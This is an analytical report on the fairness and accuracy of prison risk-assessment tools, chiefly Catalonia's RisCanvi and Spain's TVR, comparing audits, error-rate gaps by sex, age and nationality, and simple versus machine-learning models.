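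Suppose 800 men and 200 women have identical records, and 50% of the men and 30% of the women will reoffend. A tool that ignores sex gives all of them a risk of 46%. With a cut-off of 40%, the service labels all 200 women high risk, although their actual risk is 30%. A tool that includes sex gives the women a risk of 30%, so the service does not label them high risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider it discriminatory to ignore sex in such a case, because the service would detain women with a fairly low risk while releasing men with a higher one.

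Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. When Eric Loomis objected to this, the state's supreme court approved the practice because it made the predictions more accurate. But Loomis had argued only that the practice violated his right to due process, so the court did not decide whether it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The argument against including sex is that a court should judge people by what they have done, even if that makes its predictions less accurate. In the same example, including sex raises the men's risk from 46% to 50%, so a cut-off of 48% would now label all of them high risk. A man could fairly complain that a woman with the same record would go free, and that half of the men labelled high risk will not reoffend. The philosopher Frederick Schauer argues more generally that equality sometimes requires ignoring real differences. Airports,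 for example, screen everyone's bags even though some passengers pose less risk than others.

Group statistics may also be misleading. In the 1970s, Oklahoma let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21 because police arrested more young men for drunk driving. In *Craig v. Boren*, Justice Brennan of the US Supreme Court doubted the figures, suggesting that police arrested reckless young men while reckless young women were "chivalrously escorted home". A recidivism tool that subtracts points for being female could likewise understate women's risk if police or courts are more lenient with women.

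Hellman gives a different reason for including protected characteristics, even race. Unstable housing, for instance, may predict reoffending better among white people than among black people. A tool that includes race as an input could count unstable housing only for white people, without adding points for being black. She argues that American law permits this more often than designers assume, although courts are suspicious of any government decision based on race.

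Age has a strong effect on scores. In ProPublica's analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for other factors. The equal-treatment objection is weaker for age than for sex, because everyone who lives long enough passes through both the higher-scoring and lower-scoring ages. But young defendants can't control how much their age raises their score.

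The accuracy argument is less convincing for nationality, at least in Catalonia. Whether foreigners or Spaniards reoffend more there depends on the dataset, so adding points for being foreign could make predictions worse.

Nationality would still affect RisCanvi scores indirectly if it were removed from the formula. Foreign prisoners are probably more likely to have family far away, so staff may more often mark them as lacking family support. Some philosophers, including Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, argue that such characteristics are part of what it means socially to belong to a group, so removing the group label from the data changes little.

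Sometimes a tool cannot be both calibrated and blind to group membership. Hedden imagines that the coins have lost their labels, but every coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. Accurate scores then have to depend on the room. If he had to give up one requirement, Hedden would give up blindness. A defender of equal treatment would give everyone the same score and accept that it was wrong for both rooms.

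## Measured differences in error rates between groups

AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that the Catalan justice department did not use RisCanvi data to study particular groups of prisoners because the tool's purpose was to assess individuals. Jordi Camps, of the department, described that purpose to a reporter when RisCanvi had been in use for about eleven years. University researchers published a comparison of groups in 2021, and the official audit followed in January 2024. Camps and two other prison officials worked on the audit with outside analysts.

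### The official audit

Dribia Data Research compared error rates for women and men, foreigners and Spaniards, and people under 30 and older people. The first group in each pair is the "protected" one, which has historically faced discrimination. The disparity ratio is the protected group's error rate divided by the other group's. If a tool misses 30% of foreign reoffenders and 20% of Spanish ones, the ratio is 1.5. The analysts treated ratios below 0.8 or above 1.2 as a sign of bias. They left out comparisons in which either group had fewer than 30 reoffenders.

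The researchers measured only the false negative rate for RisCanvi's screening version and only the false positive rate for the complete version, where wrongly rating someone high-risk can lead to restrictions.

| Groups compared | Outcome | Screening, ratio of FNRs | Complete, ratio of FPRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | Self-directed violence | 1.34 | – |
| | General recidivism | 0.62 | – |
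| Foreigners / Spaniards | Self-directed violence | 1.12 | 0.50 |
| | General recidivism | 1.90 | 0.56 |
| | Violent recidivism | 1.25 | – |
| | Breach of sentence conditions | – | 0.72 |
| Under 30 / 30 and over | Self-directed violence | 1.27 | 0.81 |
| | General recidivism | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| | Violent recidivism | – | 1.12 |
| | Violence in prison | – | 1.16 |
| | Breach of sentence conditions | – | 0.83 |

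A dash means that the audit lists no notable difference or that a group was too small.

The largest gap is in the screening score for general recidivism, which missed foreign reoffenders almost twice as often as Spanish ones. Among people who did not reoffend, the complete version wrongly rated Spaniards high risk more often than foreigners. Both results suggest that the formulas tend to rate foreigners as lower risk.

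The ratios do not show how many people the errors affect. If foreigners made up 30% of each comparison, as they did in the 2021 study, the audit's overall error rates would imply that the screening version missed about 60% of foreign reoffenders and 31% of Spanish ones. The complete version would have wrongly labelled about 4% of foreigners and 7% of Spaniards. Both ratios are far from 1, but the first gap would be almost 30 percentage points and the second about 3.

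Whether a missed case harms the prisoner depends on the outcome being predicted. A foreigner wrongly rated low for recidivism may get leave more easily, and the harm falls on any later victim. A woman wrongly rated low for self-harm may not get help. The analysts wanted the prison service to fix the self-harm screening score first, by adding risk factors, changing the weights or cut-offs, or even using separate formulas for different groups.

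The size of the gap between women and men is doubtful, however. The screening version missed 88.9% of all self-harm cases. Even if it missed every case among women, a ratio of 1.34 would mean it missed about 75% of cases among men. The overall figure could then reach 88.9% only if women accounted for more than half of the cases, which is unlikely in a mostly male prison population. The analysts may have used different sets of assessments in the two calculations.

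Dribia Data Research concluded that the complete version had no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality. That conclusion depends on counting only errors that put the protected group at a disadvantage. The ratios of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.72 fall outside the analysts' own range, which makes them signs of bias against Spaniards. The ratio of 1.20 for people under 30 is at the upper limit of that range, though the summary describes it as below 1.2.

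The conclusion also leaves out the complete version's false negative rates by group. Even if the analysts had compared them, the ratio might have fallen within the band despite a large gap, because the complete version misses 81% of general reoffenders. If it missed 90% of foreign reoffenders and 78% of Spanish ones, the ratio would be 1.15, which is acceptable. But it would identify 10% of the foreign reoffenders and 22% of the Spanish ones, a ratio of 0.45.

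In the complete version of RisCanvi, people convicted of property offences were more likely than average to be wrongly rated high risk for each of the five outcomes. Prison officials pointed out that these prisoners often have long criminal careers and so a higher risk of reoffending. Their higher false positive rate may therefore reflect how risk is distributed in the group rather than a harsher standard.

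### Similar average scores but unequal ranking

Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo (2021) tested RisCanvi's scores rather than its risk levels. Of the 2,027 people in their study, about 70% were Spanish and 74% were over 30. The study included too few women to compare the sexes.

Their error rates do not need a cut-off. The generalized false positive rate is the average score, as a probability, of people who did not reoffend. The generalized false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the score among people who did, so a rate of 0.78 means that reoffenders had an average score of 0.22. For general recidivism, the results were:

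| Group | AUC | Average score of reoffenders | Average score of non-reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Foreigners | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Over 30 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Under 30 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The AUCs show that the score ranked foreigners and young people only a little better than chance. Spanish reoffenders scored 8 points higher on average than Spanish non-reoffenders, but among foreigners the difference was only 4 points. The false positive rate does not measure this difference because it leaves out the reoffenders. The score looks fair if judged by the last column alone, because people who did not reoffend had almost the same average score in every group.

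A tool can have the same false positive rate in two groups even though its high-risk labels are correct less often in one of them. Suppose each group contains 85 people who do not reoffend and 15 who do, and the tool labels 12 of the 85 high risk in both, a false positive rate of 14%. If it also labels 7 reoffenders high risk in the first group but only 3 in the second, 37% of the high-risk labels are correct in the first group and 20% in the second.

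Chance probably does not explain the low AUC for foreigners. The study included about 600 foreigners, and at most about 93 of them reoffended, since their reoffending rate was below average. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a confidence interval of about 0.52 to 0.66 at its narrowest, which is below the figure for Spaniards. Missing information is one possible cause. Foreigners may have convictions abroad that Catalan staff do not know about, and someone who leaves Spain can reoffend without appearing in Catalan records. The study did not test either explanation.

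For violent recidivism, the pattern was almost the reverse. The AUCs were fairly close, at 0.76 for Spaniards and 0.72 for foreigners, but among people who did not reoffend, Spaniards had a higher average score (0.08) than foreigners (0.05). According to the study, nationality is an input to the violent recidivism formula but not to the general one.

The audit's ratio of 0.56 for general recidivism and the nearly equal averages of 0.14 and 0.13 can both be correct. Only about 6% of non-reoffenders score above the audit's cut-off, and two groups with similar averages can have very different shares of people at the top of the scale. The two studies also covered different people.

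### The Eticas audit

Eticas, a company that audits algorithms, reached a much harsher verdict in July 2024. Its audit was "adversarial", meaning Eticas worked without access to the system or its code. According to Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, researchers interviewed prisoners and people who work inside and outside the justice system, and compared public data on prisoners and reoffending with RisCanvi's risk factors. According to Desmarais, in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has ‘substantial deficiencies,’ audit finds*, the data covered about 3,600 people released in 2015.

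The company concluded that RisCanvi was neither reliable nor fair. It found that the relationships between risk factors and ratings were arbitrary, and reported that prisoners often did not know their risk level and had little legal help to challenge it. Women in AI's *Announcing the Results of the First DIVERSIFAIR Audit* (2024), a summary by a project partner, adds that the static factors were biased against people from difficult backgrounds. Neither summary gives error rates by group.

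Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who led the design of RisCanvi, objected that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015. He told Desmarais that in 2016 it began to distinguish between types of reoffending, which he believes reduced the number of people wrongly classified as reoffenders. He is partly right, since the general recidivism formula did not exist in 2015 and the formula for breach of sentence conditions has changed since then. But RisCanvi had separate scores for different outcomes from the start, and its violent recidivism formula has stayed the same since 2011, so findings about that formula would not be out of date just because the prisoners left prison in 2015.

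The official audit also used data on people released in 2015, apparently from the same public file of 3,562 records. However, Dribia Data Research obtained a version with identifiers, so its analysts could link the file to the prison service's own assessments and apply the current formulas. They also found serious gaps in the original file. It showed every risk factor as absent for 855 people, and nobody had data from both the screening and complete versions of RisCanvi. If Eticas used the file as it stood, these gaps could have made RisCanvi's ratings look more arbitrary than they were. An Eticas researcher acknowledged to Computer Weekly that an adversarial audit can never assess a system fully, because some parts remain out of reach. She argued that such audits are valuable for showing a system's effects on society.

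The official audit compared error rates by sex, age and nationality, while Eticas's audit focused more on whether prisoners can understand and challenge their ratings, and whether the tool's factors put disadvantaged people at a further disadvantage. Eticas's founder, Gemma Galdón, had already warned in El Periódico's *Catalunya usa un algoritmo para ayudar a decidir* (2021) that the tool could overestimate the danger from people in disadvantaged groups and help keep them in prison.

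The official audit did not compare RisCanvi's error rates by income, mental health or drug use. Poverty can raise a prisoner's score, but that does not by itself show that the tool overestimates poor prisoners' risk. Testing for that would require comparing how often poor and better-off prisoners with the same score reoffend, and neither audit reports such a comparison.

### Spain's older Risk Variables Table

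When Spain's central government prisons consider temporary leave, they use an older table called the Risk Variables Table (TVR, from its Spanish initials), which comes from a 1993 study. The prison service never published the table's weights. Fanega, Fresneda Portillo and Beltrán Camacho (2024) set out the whole formula in *Publicación del algoritmo penitenciario TVR*, after finding the missing part in an undated report held by a few university libraries.

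The TVR is a logistic regression with ten factors, including nationality, drug dependence, previous convictions, past escapes and the distance from the prison to the place of leave. Each answer has a weight, V:

x = −3.238 + V₁ + V₂ + … + V₁₀

score = 1,000 × e^x / (1 + e^x)

A conversion table then turns the score into a percentage from 5% to 100% and one of seven risk levels. The lowest possible score is about 884 out of 1,000, which as a probability would mean an 88% risk for even the safest prisoner, so neither the score nor the converted percentage should be read as a literal probability.

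Nationality can outweigh almost everything else. The formula gives the following results for people who have the most favourable answer on all nine other factors:

| Nationality and ties | Weight | Score | Converted risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniard, or foreigner settled in Spain | 1.5435 | 884 | 5% | Very low |
| Citizen of another EU country with good ties and support | 3.0870 | 973 | 75% | Fairly high |
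| Foreigner with reliable people or groups responsible for them during leave | 4.6305 | 994 | 95% | Very high |
| Foreigner with no ties and nobody responsible for them | 6.1740 | 999 | 100% | Maximum |

A Spaniard would need, for example, an untreated drug addiction, a long criminal career, previous convictions and no recent leave to reach 75%. A Spaniard with the worst answer on every factor except escapes would reach 95%, still below a foreigner with no ties and no other risk factor. In the official audit, RisCanvi's errors ran in the opposite direction, because its formulas tended to rate foreigners lower.

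Fanega and colleagues calculated the result for all 6,144 possible combinations of answers. Only nine gave a low or very low risk, while more than 99% gave an elevated risk or worse. They saw this as evidence of bias towards false positives, though they acknowledged that some combinations are more common than others. The percentage is a poor guide to real prisoners' results because three-quarters of the combinations describe foreigners who do not count as settled, and three-quarters include a past escape. Only 384 describe a Spaniard or settled foreigner with no escape that still counts.

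The TVR is meant to predict misuse of prison leave. Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* reports that only 83 of the nearly 1,500 prisoners in the original study were from outside the European Union and had no ties to Spain, and only 62 were women. The formula was right in 53% to 70% of cases, depending on the risk level. There is still a reasonable argument for including ties to Spain, because a person with no home in the country may be less likely to return to prison.

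Nobody has published the TVR's error rates for foreigners and Spaniards. When Civio's journalists asked for data on the tool's results, the interior ministry replied that it could not analyse the results statistically. The selective labels problem described earlier would also affect any test, and the formula makes that problem worse by adding points if a prisoner has had no leave in the last two years.

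The weight on nationality can affect court decisions. Civio found 250 rulings from 2024 in which provincial courts cited the TVR, and in 206 of them the court based its decision on the TVR result. Daniel Amelang, a defence lawyer, said that courts sometimes give a prisoner's foreign nationality and high TVR score as two separate reasons for refusing leave, although the nationality caused the high score.

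### Race, ethnicity and sex in other countries

The best-known American evidence on race outside the COMPAS dispute concerns the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism*, studied 34,794 people under federal supervision. Black and white people with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. But black people scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on average, and criminal history accounted for about two-thirds of the difference.

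Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo cite the PCRA and two tools for young offenders as examples of tools without racial bias. This is true of the PCRA in the sense that the same score predicts similar rates of rearrest across racial groups, but its error rates can still differ. Because black people have higher scores on average, a single cut-off will probably produce more false positives among them, as it did with COMPAS. Unequal policing could also inflate both their criminal records and their rearrests, which comparing rearrest rates at the same score cannot detect.

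The National Institute of Justice's 2021 review of PATTERN, the risk assessment tool used in US federal prisons, found that it overpredicted general reoffending for many black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people, but underpredicted violent reoffending for some minority groups. Because the direction of the errors differed between the two scores, they cannot be described simply as bias for or against one group, and correcting the general score would not correct the violent one.

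Tools that ignore sex tend to overestimate women's risk. ProPublica's figures for COMPAS showed this, and Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo cite a later study with the same result. Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp (2016) found the same for the PCRA in a sample of 14,310 people. The PCRA predicted rearrest well for both sexes, but women were less likely to be rearrested than men with the same score.

In England and Wales, the OASys predictors were less accurate at ranking Asian, black and mixed-ethnicity people by risk of reoffending than at ranking white people, according to a 2015 collection of government research edited by Robin Moore. After adjustment for differences in the groups' risk profiles, accuracy for non-violent reoffending was still lower for all minority ethnic groups, and accuracy for violent reoffending was still lower for black and mixed-ethnicity people. These results predate the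 current versions of the formulas.

The Canadian evidence mainly concerns risk scores rather than error rates. In 2020 the *Globe and Mail* newspaper analysed federal prisoners' risk assessments and found that black and Indigenous prisoners were more likely than white prisoners to get worse scores, even after adjusting for other recorded differences. *Actuarial sentencing and Bias Behind Bars*, the reporter Cardoso's account of the work, mentions a class action against the prison service over its tools. A difference in scores could reflect a real difference in reoffending, so a test of accuracy also needs data on how many prisoners in each group reoffended at each score.

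In 2018, the Supreme Court of Canada considered the lack of such tests in a case brought by Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner. It ruled that the prison service had broken its legal duty to use accurate information by relying on several psychological and risk assessment tools without checking that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The court faulted the service for failing to investigate a concern it had known about for years, but did not find that the tools were biased.

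### Uncertainty in small groups

Checking a tool for every group is hard because the groups soon become very small. Petersen and colleagues showed this with 4,652 records of young people in Catalonia who had completed an educational programme after a conviction. About 34% reoffended within five years. They trained their own model on most of the records and tested it on 20%, about 930 people. They divided the test group by sex, age, area of origin and province, and by combinations of these, and kept the 41 overlapping groups that had at least 100 people.

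The researchers measured the uncertainty by bootstrapping. For each group, they drew 200 random samples of the same size from its members, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the model's accuracy on each one. The results varied so much in the small groups that the researchers considered it nearly impossible to say whether the model was fair.

Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an AUC of 0.70 a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.81 in a group of 100 people with 34 reoffenders. The true value could be close to the 0.59 that RisCanvi achieved for foreigners, or higher than any AUC for adult tools in the comparison table above. Also, if 41 separate groups all had the same true accuracy, about two of their intervals would miss it by chance.

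Some calibration measures also make a tool look less well calibrated for small groups than it is. Suppose a tool correctly gives each of ten people a 30% risk. There is still about a 30% chance that at most one or at least five of them will reoffend, which looks like a large prediction error. These errors mostly average out in a large group but not in a small one. An auditor who ignored this could conclude that a tool was badly calibrated for a minority when it was equally well calibrated for everyone. Petersen and colleagues use a measure that corrects for most of this effect and recommend publishing each group's results with confidence intervals instead of only a ratio.

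The official RisCanvi audit gives ratios without intervals. If 30% of the people in its data were foreigners and 26% were under 30, as in the 2021 study, the approximate intervals for general recidivism would be:

| Comparison | Ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign reoffenders missed by screening | 1.90 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| Foreigners wrongly rated high by the complete version | 0.56 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
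| People under 30 wrongly rated high by the complete version | 1.20 | 0.8 to 1.8 |

The differences by nationality are therefore probably real, although the second difference could be much smaller than it looks. The result for people under 30 is compatible with both no difference and a false alarm rate almost twice that of older people.

The audit's minimum of 30 reoffenders per group is too low for its tolerance band of 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a tool misses 40% of reoffenders in each of two groups, one with 30 reoffenders and the other with many more. The measured ratio of their miss rates will fall outside the band more than a third of the time, even though the true rates are equal. To reduce this to about 5% of tests, the smaller group would need about 175 reoffenders. Catalan prisons probably release too few women each year to reach that number, so an auditor would have to combine several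 years of releases.

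## Simple scores, machine learning and equally accurate models

RisCanvi's weights date from 2010 and 2017, and its formula for general recidivism misses most reoffenders. Researchers trained new models on more recent records in 2021, 2024 and 2026, and each time the new model predicted better than RisCanvi. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the data and on the measure of accuracy.

### Gains in ranking accuracy

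In 2021, Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo trained several models on the records of 2,027 people. A logistic regression did best, ahead of a neural network and a support vector machine. Its AUC was 0.76 for violent recidivism, compared with 0.72 for RisCanvi, and 0.73 for general recidivism, compared with 0.70. The regression still relied on RisCanvi, since its inputs included each person's average RisCanvi score.

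In another paper from the same year, Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo tested a neural network on 2,028 people, chosen in much the same way. For violent recidivism, its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.68 for RisCanvi. RisCanvi's AUC differed by 0.04 between the two papers, as much as the logistic regression's advantage in the first. The researchers concluded that such small gains would not justify replacing RisCanvi. They saw more value in being able to retrain a model as the prison population changes.

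In the official audit, Dribia Data Research tried CatBoost, a form of gradient boosting. CatBoost builds many small decision trees, one after another. Each tree sorts people by a few of their answers and adjusts their scores to reduce the errors left by the earlier trees. Dribia gave the model all 43 items and tested it on the 20% of the data set aside for that purpose.

| Outcome, complete version | AUC of RisCanvi | AUC of CatBoost |
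|---|---|---|
| Self-directed violence | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Violence in prison | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Breach of sentence conditions | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| General recidivism | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Violent recidivism | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The gain for violent recidivism could easily be due to chance. A fifth of the audit's data contains only about 33 violent reoffenders, so each AUC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.10. The margin for general recidivism is about ±0.05, and the gain is 0.07. Comparing two formulas on the same people is more precise than these margins suggest, but the audit does not test the difference.

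There was far more data on what happens inside prison, and the gains there were mostly larger. However, the same prisoner can have several assessments, and Dribia does not say whether it kept them together when it split the data into training and test sets. If it did not, the model may have done well partly because it had trained on other assessments of the same people.

The largest gain, for breach of sentence conditions, is also doubtful. RisCanvi's 0.57 in this table matches the audit's result for the screening version. The audit's result for the complete version on all the data was 0.64. Starting from 0.64, the improvement would be 16% instead of the 30% that Dribia reported. Some improvement is plausible, because the current formula uses only one of the ten items that were most important in the CatBoost model for this outcome.

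Dribia also calculated that, for self-directed violence, CatBoost could identify about 70% of cases instead of 50% with the same share of false alarms. A CatBoost score is too complicated to calculate by hand, but a method called SHAP can show how much each answer raised or lowered a prisoner's score.

### Integer scores and the rule on progress

Singh and Castillo tested whether a formula simple enough to print on a card could do as well as CatBoost. They used SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), a method by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin that produces a weighted sum with whole-number weights. Each weight had to be between 0 and 9, or 25, 50 or 100.

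Suppose a scorecard starts everyone at −5 points, then adds 4 for drug abuse and 2 for criminal friends. It predicts reoffending if the total is above zero. A prisoner with both problems scores −5 + 4 + 2 = 1, so the card predicts reoffending. If the drug problem ends, the total falls to −3 and the card no longer predicts reoffending.

Singh and Castillo coded every item so that a higher value meant a worse situation, and did not allow negative weights, so progress on an item can never raise a prisoner's score. RisCanvi has no such rule. Progress may not lower the score, though, because an item can have a weight of zero. The rule also protects prisoners only while the model stays the same, since an updated model might give less weight to the item on which someone has improved.

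Finding the best whole-number weights is a hard search problem. The researchers ran the search for four hours from each of ten starting points. The search ended without proof that its card was the best possible, but most of the improvement came in the first half hour. They then tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019, 29% of whom reoffended within five years. The last column of the table follows from the error rates and this base rate.

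| Model | FPR | FNR | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 5.2% | 84.3% | 71.5% | 55.3% | about 55% |
| CatBoost | 46.6% | 12.1% | 63.6% | 70.7% | about 44% |
| SLIM | 43.0% | 17.0% | 64.6% | 70.0% | about 44% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of reoffenders whom a model labels high risk and the share of non-reoffenders whom it does not. SLIM and CatBoost are almost equal on this measure, and both score about 15 percentage points higher than RisCanvi. RisCanvi has the highest overall accuracy of the three, but only because it labels so few people high risk. Labelling nobody high risk would have been correct for about 71% of people, the share who did not reoffend.

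### How much of the gap comes from the cut-off

RisCanvi wrongly labelled 5% of non-reoffenders high risk, compared with 43% for SLIM. A tool with a cut-off as strict as RisCanvi's will have low balanced accuracy even if it ranks people well.

In the audit, the balanced accuracy of RisCanvi's complete formula for general recidivism depended on the cut-off. It was 56% when only "high" ratings counted as predictions of reoffending, and 60% when "medium" ratings counted too. The screening formula, which ranks people about equally well but has a looser cut-off, had a balanced accuracy of 64%.

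A rough calculation can separate the two causes. Suppose the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow two bell curves of the same width. If RisCanvi's cut-off were loose enough to give it SLIM's FPR of 43%, it would identify about 67% of reoffenders, and its balanced accuracy would be 62%. So about 7 points of the 15-point gap in balanced accuracy would come from the cut-off and 8 from better ranking. At RisCanvi's strict cut-off, SLIM would identify about 31% of reoffenders, compared with RisCanvi's 16%, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than the published comparison suggests.

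On the same assumption, CatBoost's error rates imply an AUC of about 0.81, far above the 0.69 that Dribia found with the same method. Singh and Castillo had several times as much training data, which may explain part of the difference. They do not report AUCs, so their results are much harder to compare with earlier work. Other researchers can request the data from the Catalan justice department and calculate the AUCs.

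Choosing a measure also means judging how bad each kind of error is. Balanced accuracy weights the FPR and the FNR equally, so with a base rate of 29%, one missed reoffender counts as much as about 2.4 false alarms. A prison service that considers the two errors equally bad would prefer a cut-off that flags fewer people than SLIM's does.

### A training set without recent non-reoffenders

The training data included people released in 2015–2018 only if they had reoffended. The way SLIM scores errors corrects for the resulting surplus of reoffenders, but not for changes over time.

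Suppose an item is unrelated to reoffending, but staff mark it as present for 30% of people released before 2015 and, because their recording habits change, for 50% of those released later. In the training data, the item would still be present for 37% of reoffenders and only 30% of non-reoffenders, because all the later records belong to reoffenders. A model could therefore treat the item as a risk factor and produce more false alarms in the test year, when half the people would have it.

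SLIM's FPR rose from 26% in the training data to 43% in the test year, and CatBoost's rose from 26% to 47%. The imbalance and the fall in recidivism between the two periods may have contributed. The later records probably also contain too many people who reoffended quickly, since slower reoffenders had not yet been identified.

Singh and Castillo did not publish the results that led them to keep the incomplete years. A survival model could have included the missing people as censored instead of dropping them.

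The jump in false alarms suggests that the models could be improved and that their cut-offs may have been too low for the people they were tested on.

### Why complex models gain so little

SLIM's near tie with CatBoost fits other research. Wang and colleagues compared simple and complex models at predicting six kinds of offence over two periods, using data from Florida and Kentucky. The complex models were not significantly better on any of the twelve tasks. Several simple models predicted better than COMPAS or the Public Safety Assessment, but models trained in one state did worse in the other. So a retrained model's advantage may come partly from local data rather than a better method.

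*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* lists earlier machine-learning studies of recidivism, whose AUCs ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Seven of these studies tried generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, and these models did best in five of them.

Medical researchers have found much the same. According to *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, machine learning does best with large datasets, images or text, and many predictors that interact in complicated ways. Clinical records are usually small, noisy tables with a few predictors whose effects mostly add together. Offenders' records are similar. *Man and machine* describes the usual inputs as little more than age, criminal history, pending charges and employment, and reports that advanced machine learning is rare in the tools in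 use.

Published results for complex models should also be treated with caution. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 such models from 38 studies. The AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but 31 of the studies had a high risk of bias, only eight reported calibration and only three tested a model on outside data. Half of the models had fewer than ten violent people per predictor in their training data. The guidelines recommend more than 20 for methods of this kind, because a model trained on too few can easily overfit. Dribia's CatBoost model for violent recidivism had only about three violent reoffenders per item.

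### Equalizing one error rate

A more accurate model can have larger gaps in scores between groups. Among people in the 2021 study who did not reoffend, those under 30 had an average score 1.38 times that of older people under the logistic regression and 1.03 times under RisCanvi. But the regression ranked young people by risk more accurately, with an AUC of 0.67 compared with 0.58 for RisCanvi. Which model is fairer depends on whether the smaller score gap or the more accurate ranking matters more.

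Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo tried to reduce the gaps with a method that Geoff Pleiss and colleagues published in 2017. It equalizes one kind of error between groups, in this case the average score of non-reoffenders, by making predictions worse for the group with the lower error. The scores stay calibrated within each group.

Suppose 15% of a group reoffend, and its non-reoffenders have an average score of 11%, compared with 13% in the other group. The method picks half of the first group at random and gives each of them a score of 15%. This raises the non-reoffenders' average to 13%, matching the other group. The scores remain calibrated because 15% of people picked at random do reoffend. But for half the group, the scores no longer depend on anything in their individual records.

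| Model and outcome | Groups compared | Ratio before | Ratio after | AUC for the changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, violent | Spaniards / foreigners | 1.64 | 1.38 | Foreigners: 0.85 to 0.64 |
| RisCanvi, violent | Spaniards / foreigners | 1.44 | 1.28 | Foreigners: 0.72 to 0.62 |
| Logistic regression, general | Spaniards / foreigners | 1.30 | 1.27 | Foreigners: 0.68 to 0.61 |
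| Logistic regression, general | Under 30 / over 30 | 1.38 | 1.22 | Over 30: 0.78 to 0.63 |

The gaps narrowed but did not close. In these four cases, no Spaniard or young person got a better prediction, while foreigners and older people got much worse ones. Corbett-Davies and Goel objected to exactly this kind of equality. Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo acknowledge that the method increased other inequalities, but conclude that prisons should not introduce machine learning without some correction for bias. Their results, however, are a good reason to look for a different correction.

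### Searching among near-optimal models

Many different sets of weights can be almost equally accurate, and some treat groups more equally than others. Statisticians call all such models together a Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting but believable accounts of a crime. Singh and Castillo searched this set with a method they call FairSLIM.

FairSLIM starts from a SLIM card and accepts any other card whose balanced error is at most, say, one percentage point higher. It then looks among these for the card that minimizes the largest gap in FPR or FNR between any two groups, defined by age, sex and nationality. It doesn't need to compare every pair of groups, because the largest gap is always between the group with the highest rate and the one with the lowest.

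With a tolerance of one point, FairSLIM's largest gap in the 2019 test was about 5 points, while RisCanvi had gaps of 7.5 points in the false positive rate and 15 in the false negative rate. FairSLIM reduced the gaps with almost no loss of accuracy because, unlike the Pleiss method, it does not add random errors to anyone's score.

However, ordinary SLIM already had small gaps in the test year, at 2.5 points in the FPR and 5.9 in the FNR, compared with 30 and 16 points in the training data. The search therefore had little to correct in the test, and the large change between the datasets suggests that the gaps are unstable. Women make up less than 4% of the releases, so the test group probably includes only about 70 of them. A different prediction for one woman could change the women's FPR by about 2 points.

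Chouldechova's identity also implies that, when groups reoffend at different rates, equal error rates make a high-risk label less reliable for the group that reoffends less. In the full dataset, 50% of people under 30 reoffended, compared with 36% of older people. With an FPR of 28% and an FNR of 31% in both groups, a high-risk label would be right for 71% of the young people who received it and 58% of the older ones. A judge who treated the label the same way in both groups would be too strict with older prisoners or too lenient with young ones.

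A US National Institute of Justice forecasting competition judged models on accuracy, measured by Brier scores, and on equality, measured by the differences in their FPRs between groups. Circo and Wheeler (2025) describe their entry in *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model*. The equality measure needs care, because a model that labels nobody high risk has an FPR of zero in every group.

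### When equally accurate models disagree

Two models may be equally accurate but wrong about different people, so a prisoner's risk level can depend on which one the service happened to choose. This is called predictive multiplicity. Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, consider it a danger in legal decisions, but point out that it is not always harmful, since some deliberate randomness can prevent every institution from rejecting the same people.

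Singh and Castillo measure the problem by self-consistency, the probability that two models picked at random from a pool make the same prediction about a person. They also proved a lower bound on its average that depends only on how often the models are wrong.

If ten models are each wrong about 30% of people, then on average three models are wrong about each person. Agreement is lowest when the errors are spread evenly, so that exactly three models are wrong about each person and seven are right. In that case, 3 × 7 = 21 of the 45 pairs of models disagree, and the average self-consistency is 24/45, or about 53%. If all ten models are instead wrong about the same 30% of people, they always agree.

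For K models with an average error of L, the general formula is:

average self-consistency ≥ 1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / [K(K − 1)/2]

Here μ = K × L is the average number of models that are wrong about a person, and δ is the part of μ after the decimal point. In the example μ is exactly 3, so δ is 0.

FairSLIM's pool contained 78 models. With an average error of 35%, roughly SLIM's error in the test year, the formula gives a minimum self-consistency of about 54%. The actual figure was 91%. The models had quite different weights but mostly made the same mistakes.

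Although any two models agreed on 91% of people on average, all 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the 1,881 people in the test group. For the remaining people, more than 500, at least one model disagreed with the rest. Two random models agreed on these people only about 70% of the time, the same rate as if 64 models made one prediction and 14 made the other. Most of these people had scores close to the cut-off.

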